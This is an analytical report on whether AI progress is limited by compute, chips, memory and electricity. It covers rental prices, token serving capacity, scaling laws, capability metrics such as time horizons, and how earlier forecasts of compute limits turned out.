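Rents also suggest that building more capacity would be profitable. A March 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the cost of renting computing capacity at $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. Repaying that sum over five years at 7.75 percent interest would cost about $8.7 billion a year, or $7.9 billion per gigawatt. Electricity adds roughly $0.5 billion. Rents are therefore at least $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt above these two costs, though the owner also has to pay for staff and repairs and bear the risk that rents fall. When a product sells for clearly more than it costs to make and output still lags behind orders, supply is probably the constraint.

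The price increases understate the shortage, because AI companies have also rationed computing power in other ways. Anthropic told subscribers in March 2026 that they would use up their limits faster at busy times. OpenAI began to shut down its video generator, Sora, as use of its programming tool grew. Heim thinks that companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices so that everybody can use their products, but that they will eventually ration computing power through prices. Until then, the price of a $20 subscription will not reflect the shortage.

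### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Buyers want AI chips mostly to train models or to serve models to users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) directly compared supply with demand for serving. In May 2026 it estimated how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters. Companies had about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

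A model first reads the user's input, which is mostly arithmetic, and then writes its output one token at a time. For each new token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and their record of the conversation from memory. Chips can do arithmetic for one group of requests while they fetch data for another, so the total time is that of the slower activity. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips with B requests in progress, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's simplified calculation gives

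time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The first quantity is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for moving data. The rack produces 1,000B tokens in that time. With few requests, fetching the parameters takes most of the time, and additional requests add little to it. At about 870 requests the two times are equal, and output reaches its maximum of around 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, more requests make each user wait longer without raising output.

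Epoch AI refined this calculation and compared it with 111 test runs on real hardware. The chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. The table shows the totals for all racks and adds the input tokens the chips would read at the same time.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
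|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 160 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Long requests reduce output so much because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Such requests are typical of AI agents, systems such as programming assistants that work through a task in many steps.

The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting input and output. At that rate, the chips in the table could handle the world's traffic at least 13 times over. But AI companies use a large share of their chips for research and training, some of their models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6, and they need enough capacity for the busiest hours, so the gap does not mean most of the chips are idle.

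Epoch AI's concern is growth. It estimates that serving capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the tokens processed by Google and by all providers have both grown about tenfold. If capacity is now S and demand is D, and they grow by factors of g_S and g_D each year, demand catches up after

T = ln(S/D) / ln(g_D/g_S)

years. Starting from a capacity 13 times as large as demand, this takes 2.4 years.

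Potential demand from programmers could cause a shortage much earlier. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, capacity is 6 billion output tokens a second, which exceeds the higher estimate, though at these growth rates demand would catch up within five months. For the longest requests, capacity is only 500 million, which is already too low to meet the higher estimate. When a shortage occurs therefore depends mostly on how intensively programmers will use AI, the least certain number in the comparison.

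The tenfold growth is also hard to interpret. Companies served those tokens, so supply must have grown tenfold as well. If capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, providers must have cut the computing needed per token by a factor of about 2.9, or moved chips to serving from other work. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the growth came from small models. If most of it did, demand for large models may not be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage was near or had already begun, and rents and usage limits support that conclusion better than the token counts do.

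Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October and November 2026 report that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power measured in 8-bit operations. The higher figure comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this measure, tenfold growth in demand would outpace supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. The May and November estimates of capacity use different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that growth sped up.

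Supply of a single product can grow quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. New capacity from all suppliers combined grew more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 percent a quarter. Chips from different designers use the same wafers and memory, so a large increase for one designer can leave less for the others.

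Demand seems to be growing even faster in some places. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of programming agents roughly every month, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A year at that pace would multiply their use by about 4,000, so the pace cannot last. The researchers also don't pay those prices, so their use is a poor measure of what a paying customer would buy.

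### The cost of electricity for an AI data center

Analysts disagree more about electricity than about chips. The disagreement begins with cost. At New Carlisle, a site of 1.1 gigawatts running at full capacity all year would use

1.1 GW × 8,760 hours = 9.6 TWh

of electricity. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, this costs about $580 million. Writing off $35 billion of capital over five years costs $7 billion a year. The table shows how the total changes with the price of power.

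| Price per MWh | Electricity per year | Electricity and capital per year | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.58 billion | $7.6 billion | |
| $120 | $1.16 billion | $8.2 billion | 8% |
| $300 | $2.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 31% |
| $600 | $5.8 billion | $12.8 billion | 69% |

Doubling the price of power raises the total cost by only 8 percent. The calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the buildings wear out as quickly as the chips, but correcting for either would change the result little. Electricity's share of the cost should not rise quickly as chips improve, because computing per watt has been growing about as fast as computing per dollar. Even at the higher share that Epoch AI projected for a 2030 training cluster in its 2024 report, a developer could afford to pay double for power.

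A company that already has the chips can afford to pay far more for electricity. If chips rent for $10 billion a year per gigawatt, they bring in about $1,100 for every megawatt-hour they use. The owner would be better off paying almost any price up to that level, which is nearly 20 times the assumed $60, than leaving the chips idle while waiting for a cheap connection.

### Whether money can buy electricity sooner

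Both sides of the dispute accept that developers will pay for power. In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity the binding constraint on American computing power. It reported that new data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, waited up to seven years for power, and that developers cared far more about how soon they could get it than about its price. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further and claims that power, rather than chips, sets the upper limit on how fast companies can add computing capacity.

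Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, as arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also published by Epoch AI, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for whatever source of power is available. This leaves open whether a faster source exists at any price.

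xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, is the best example for both sides. The company faced a long wait for grid power, so it rented gas generators that arrive by road, which cost much more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. The generators helped to power the 140-megawatt site, which xAI finished in 122 days. Spending more clearly saved time for this one company at this one site.

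It is less clear that the whole industry could do the same. CSIS found that the main gas turbine manufacturers had orders stretching beyond 2028. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but a developer that ordered turbines in early 2025 was unlikely to have them running before 2030. Someone who pays for an earlier place in the queue gets power sooner but makes another customer wait. According to Heim, the turbine industry had not grown for a decade and was as doubtful as TSMC about requests for many times its usual output. It can probably grow, since American companies installed over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. In 2025 they had between 30 and 70 gigawatts in development for completion by 2030.

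Power projects also face local limits. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose near xAI's site after the company installed the turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. A developer can pay for cleaner equipment, but a city that doesn't want the plant may still refuse a permit.

**Flexible use of the grid.** Power companies build enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, and much of it is unused the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of additional demand if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. For a site that otherwise runs constantly, that cut equals 22 hours of full shutdown a year. At current rents, the cut would cost $25 million to $33 million per gigawatt, which is trivial compared with the value of an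 earlier connection.

CSIS says that there is effectively no spare capacity nationally. The two claims are compatible, because CSIS counts what is available during the peak and the 76 gigawatts are available at other times. Data centers may not be able to use that power, because training runs need a steady supply and stopping thousands of chips together is difficult. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. Utilities would also have to agree to connect customers on the condition that they cut their use during the peak.

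**Solar, wind and batteries** are quick to build, but they provide less than their rated capacity suggests. CSIS uses factors from PJM, the largest American grid operator, for the share of each source's capacity that the grid can count on at peak demand: 95 percent for nuclear, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. By these factors, a new gigawatt of demand needs about 1.3 gigawatts of gas plants or 7.7 gigawatts of solar panels. In January 2025, developers in Texas had applied to connect 28 gigawatts of gas, 38 of wind and 153 of solar, or about 55 gigawatts of dependable capacity by PJM's factors. They had also applied to connect 165 gigawatts of batteries, which can shift solar power to the evening but run out after a few hours. Many of these projects will never be built, but Texas attracts far more of them because it connects new plants quickly and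 has fewer barriers to permits. Supply therefore depends on state rules as well as on price.

**Connections and equipment.** New power plants don't help a data center that can't connect to the grid. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, reports that the utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers because its grid cannot absorb the load. Until the utility lifts the pause, the supply of new grid power is fixed for developers in its territory, though they can generate their own power or build elsewhere. Sites that train models can move more easily than those in Northern Virginia, which need to be near users and existing networks. CSIS expected data center capacity to more than double in 29 states.

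NYU DRI reports that electrical transformers, which took 24 to 30 months to arrive before the AI boom, now take four or five years. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data center capacity planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. A lack of power may not explain all of this, since developers often announce more than they build. Construction spending was nearly four times as high in early 2026 as a year before, which suggests that electricity has not stopped the industry from growing.

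In March 2025, CSIS described companies with more chips than they could power, but events since then have mostly supported Epoch AI's view. According to CNAS, chips had become the tightest limit by 2026. Wei said that TSMC's customers told him silicon was their bottleneck, and OpenAI executives named chips as theirs in February and memory in March. Microsoft was still mainly worried about energy in late 2025, so the tightest limit varies between companies. The rent on a three-year-old chip has risen, and there would be little reason for that if power were the upper bound for the industry as a whole, as *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* claims.

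This evidence is weaker for the years ahead. Power may have stopped being the tightest limit partly because chips became scarcer. Ostrovsky estimates that AI data centers in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, nearly as much as all of American industry uses on average. Once the new chip factories open, developers may again have more chips than they can connect to power, and they have to order now the equipment they would need by then. CNAS adds that a company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

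Electricity prices give only a rough idea of how tight supply is. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centers. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts. Across the country, states with the most data centers often had smaller price increases than average between 2020 and 2025, perhaps because utilities could spread the cost of their existing grids over more sales. A 76 percent increase in electricity prices would raise the annual cost of the New Carlisle example by only 6 percent, but it would matter far more to households.

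### Why prices and quantities do not give the elasticity

These figures don't give a reliable elasticity of supply, because suppliers had planned most of the new capacity before rents rose. B200 rents rose by about 15 percent in a little under a quarter, and the new computing capacity sold each quarter grows by about 26 percent. Dividing the growth in capacity by the rise in rents, on a logarithmic scale, gives an elasticity of 1.6, but that treats all the growth as a response to price. If 20 percent growth was already planned, only about 5 percent could be a response to price, and the elasticity would be 0.3, or zero if all 26 percent was already planned.

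The problem is that both supply and demand shift. Suppose that buyers' demand at any given price grows by a factor v, that supply at any given price grows by a factor u, and that the elasticity of supply is e. Let d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. The price and quantity then change by

ln(price change) = (ln v − ln u) / (e + d)

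ln(quantity change) = (e ln v + d ln u) / (e + d)

If supply doesn't shift, u is 1, and dividing the second equation by the first gives exactly e. In AI, supply shifts every year, because chips improve and companies open factories they began building years ago. Suppose the true supply elasticity is 0.2, the demand elasticity is 1, and at any given price demand triples while supply grows by half. The price then rises by 78 percent and the quantity by 68 percent. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price would give an elasticity of 0.9, more than four times the true value, and lead to a large underestimate of the cost of further expansion.

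A price that barely moves can be just as misleading. TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, and AI companies limit usage instead of raising subscription prices. In both cases buyers have to wait, and the price does not reflect the unmet demand.

The public data have a more basic gap, which concerns prices. Epoch AI's dataset of chip sales gives the number of chips that each designer sold every quarter. Nvidia's sales of the H100 and its successor, the H200, rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. But the dataset assigns both chips a price of $25,000 in every quarter, because it is meant to estimate total capacity and cost. Taken literally, the data would imply that supply is infinitely elastic, since sales rose 14-fold with no change in price.

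To measure the elasticity of supply, researchers would need the prices buyers actually paid for a given amount of computing power, memory or electricity, including prepayments and the terms of long contracts. They would also need output for the same periods and the dates on which suppliers decided to add capacity, to separate responses to current prices from plans made years earlier. Finally, they would need a change in demand unrelated to production costs.

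Such changes do occur, but a shortage can hide their effects. In March 2026, when uncertainty over regulation held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. The factories kept running as before, so economists can't use the episode to estimate how output responds to price. The memory market may be more useful, because prices rose a great deal in 2025 and the industry's investment followed. If memory makers publish how many wafers they produce in 2027, 2028 and 2029, economists could compare that output with what the companies had planned before prices rose, and estimate the elasticity of supply after two, three and four years.

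## From limits on inputs to limits on capability

A shortage of chips or text would stop developers from training ever larger models, but models could still improve, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computing, and a model can use more computing to answer each question. To forecast capability from a limit on inputs, researchers need to know how inputs affect a model's prediction error and how that error affects what the model can do. They understand the first relationship much better than the second.

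### From inputs to prediction error

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team trained by following it.

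Suppose a developer increases its training data from 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3 70B's training set, to 300 trillion, the estimated stock of public text. The data term falls from about 0.08 to about 0.04. Another twentyfold increase would bring it to about 0.02. More data always helps, but each increase by the same factor helps less than the last.

The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. With these constants, the data term in the same example falls from 0.032 to 0.011, so the extra text lowers the loss by 0.021, less than half the 0.048 that the original constants give. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped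 too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The new constants also imply that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's team did when training Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70.

The advice to enlarge the model and the dataset together has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. Predictions of the loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. The example above extrapolates to datasets 30 to 600 times the size of the largest one in the original experiments.

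### From prediction error to abilities

With the refitted constants, a balanced training run of about 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would reach a loss of 1.864. A run of 2e29 FLOP, 400 times the compute, would reach 1.833, less than 2 percent lower.

But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a small improvement may come from a few places where the text depends on a correct calculation or a fact from many pages earlier. Small differences per token also add up. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, a reduction of 0.031 per token makes the actual text tens of trillions of times as probable under the larger model as under the smaller one.

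On tasks with many steps, a small change in error can also produce a large change in ability. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate by only half a percentage point. The loss doesn't determine whether a small change in error will have a small or large effect on ability. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's abilities without making it any better at predicting web pages.

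Forecasters therefore measure abilities directly and look at how they have changed with compute. One such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a statistical method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method places models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, so forecasters can compare two models even if they have not been given the same tests.

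METR's time horizon instead expresses a model's ability as the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since the professionals don't know the project beforehand. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

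### Capability if computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how far a slowdown in computing would delay longer horizons. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute. They also assumed that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that progress depends on the computing power for those experiments and not on the number of researchers. With the values they estimated or borrowed, this gives

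g_H = 0.45 × (g_C + 0.95 × g_X)

where g_H, g_C and g_X are the logarithmic growth rates of the time horizon, training compute and experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles about every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. If both grow only twofold, the doubling time is about 14 months. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because slower growth in experiments also slows the algorithms.

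The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models are further from them when the slowdown begins.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the results fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the largest models fell somewhat below it. If that bend is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

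The assumption about experiments matters most. It rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving algorithms with a fixed supply of chips, as they might if research labor can replace computing. Allowing for human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. In its original paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect because greater investment in algorithms would partly make up for limits on compute.

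The forecast also starts from a trend that has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. A limit on compute in 2028 would then delay only later milestones.

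Faster growth is also hard to reconcile with the model. In its equation, horizons can grow faster only if compute does, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute kept growing at about the same rate through July 2025. Either developers found better uses for their computing power, such as reinforcement learning, or the algorithms improved more quickly for some other reason. The link between compute and capability is probably looser than the fit to past data suggests.

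### Whether algorithms can improve without more computing

If better algorithms arrive regardless of scale, capability would keep growing after compute leveled off. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Without any improvement, capability would level off with compute, while at fiftyfold a year the end of compute growth would hardly matter.

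The index itself can narrow the range a little. At about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the following gains result.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Points a year if compute grows fourfold | Points a year if compute is flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 14 | 5 |
| 3.5-fold | 17 | 8 |
| 6-fold | 21 | 12 |
| 50-fold | 35 | 25 |

Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year after September 2024. This best fits a twofold improvement in algorithms and is hard to reconcile with a 50-fold one. The calculation is crude because outsiders know little about the compute behind recent models. If compute grew more slowly than assumed, algorithms would account for more of the rise. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold improvement, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

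All these figures express efficiency as a single multiplier that applies to every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement depended on scale. Two of the largest gains came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and from adopting Hoffmann's balance of model size and data. Both save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Developers who scaled up along with the frontier saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who kept training small models gained much less.

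This happens when a new method changes the exponent of a scaling law. Suppose, for illustration, that the avoidable error falls as compute to the power of −0.05 under an old method and −0.06 under a new one, and the two perform equally well at some small scale. At 1,000 times that scale, the old method needs 4 times as much compute to match the new one. At a million times, it needs 16 times as much. A developer that kept scaling up would measure steady "algorithmic progress" from this one invention, and the progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

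Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially and prevent researchers from discovering methods whose advantage appears only in large runs. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, unless researchers favored large-scale methods only because compute was growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that companies may keep their improvements secret, in which case developers with less compute would also fall behind in algorithms.

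The evidence suggests that if computing power stopped growing, AI capability would keep rising for some time, though more slowly than it does now. Researchers could still refine their methods at the present scale. How long this would last is much harder to estimate, because computing power has grown throughout the period in which researchers have measured algorithmic efficiency.

### Computing power used while answering

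A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it use more computing power on each one. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score among models that don't reason this way has risen by only 6 points a year. Not all of the difference comes from writing out these steps, because developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

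A developer pays for training once and spreads the expense over every user, but pays for reasoning each time someone asks a question. With a fixed number of chips, a model that uses ten times as much computing power per answer can serve only a tenth as many requests. In a chip shortage, the best systems might therefore keep improving while fewer people could afford to use them fully.

The bills are already large for heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of programming agents a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double September's. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but the chips that serve its researchers could otherwise serve customers. In a survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 percent of the team's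 computing to keep the agents for three months.

Repeated attempts at a task help less than they would if each attempt were independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition could therefore raise its success rate from about a half to two thirds at most, and only if someone or something can pick out the good attempt. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded half the time, at least one of five would succeed 97 percent of the time. Longer reasoning may solve some of the tasks it always failed, but the rest seem to need a better model.

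### Whether progress is slowing

Neither measure shows a slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index grew nearly twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. METR says on its time horizons page that it has seen no evidence of the exponential growth slowing.

METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do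 worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

In a separate investigation, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

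If that is right, capability can improve faster even if training compute doesn't grow any faster. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for the public models alone could also reflect a single jump when Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

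METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

The strongest objection to the time horizons is more about their level than their growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with internal data on real research work. By his calculation, AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the capability index are more than 30 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

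OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October they succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. The agents may be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones. Their success rate also varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

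### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. Scores level off near 100 percent, as they would if the models had stopped improving. METR (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few ones that the newest models could not do. The estimated time horizon then depends on a handful of failures, which is why the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

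Scores at the bottom of a scale have a similar problem, because models could improve for some time without raising them. For example, if no AI-designed evaluation is useful, the score is zero whether the designs are nearly good enough or hopeless.

If capability had really stopped improving, scores would stay the same from one model to the next on a test that still had many unsolved tasks of varying difficulty, even as developers used more compute. Neither the index nor the horizons show this pattern today, and it would have to last a while to mean much. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model. That period could have looked like a slowdown, but growth then nearly doubled.

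The unit of measurement can also create apparent changes in the speed of progress or hide real ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, which makes the continued growth beyond 30 minutes more impressive.

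The doubling time seems fairly reliable otherwise. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose shorter times would bias the trend, but this remains untested.

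### Whether present methods have their own ceiling

Some researchers think that present methods will stop short of human intelligence however much companies spend on them. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues that language models learn how people write about the world but not how the world works, and that more chips and text would improve the models without fixing this. In his view, human-level AI needs a different design that learns from video and other sensory data, predicts the consequences of actions, and uses those predictions to plan.

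LeCun has also made a mathematical argument about errors. If each token has an independent probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each token, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. Models would remain unable to complete long tasks unless the error rate became extremely small.

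The usual reply is that models can recover from mistakes. A reasoning model can notice an error and try something else, and a programming agent can run its code to see whether it works. Time horizons provide a rough test of this. If failures came only from random slips at a constant rate, the task length at 50 percent success would be 3.1 times the length at 80 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two lengths are about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10, so it does considerably better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. However, the uncertainty intervals are wide, and differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could produce the same result. GPT-5 has also consistently failed certain tasks, which suggests that specific things it can't do are a bigger problem than accumulated slips.

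That answers the argument about errors but not LeCun's main claim. Some evidence for that claim comes from the tests of judgment and from EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that AI struggled with the benchmark. People usually get better at a new game after a few rounds, and much valuable work depends on this kind of learning.

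Another reply is that "present methods" change. Language models that don't reason have improved slowly since 2024, as expected if scaling alone was giving smaller returns. Developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and overall progress sped up. LeCun could fairly answer that these additions work best where software can check the result, and that nobody has shown they will work for everything else.

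If there is such a ceiling, spending on chips would not raise it, but spending on research might, by producing a new method. Such research is hard to forecast because nobody knows how many new ideas it will take. The tests of judgment and of learning from experience may give the earliest sign of a ceiling. If scores on them barely improve over the next few generations of models, while the same models keep getting better at mathematics and programming, LeCun's view will look much stronger.

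## How past forecasts of limits turned out, and how uncertain present ones are

It may take years to find out whether there is a limit to what present methods can do. Forecasts of limits on inputs, such as computing power and data, are easier to check because many give a quantity and a date, and some of those dates have passed.

### The end of OpenAI's 2018 trend

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long that could last in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They held the growth rate constant and priced the compute at Google's rental rate for its TPU chips. On this path, the largest training run would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs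 boson, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

They then recalculated the June 2026 date on the assumption that a dollar would buy more and more computing. The date moved to November 2026 if the amount doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They also estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single training run would need all of them for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

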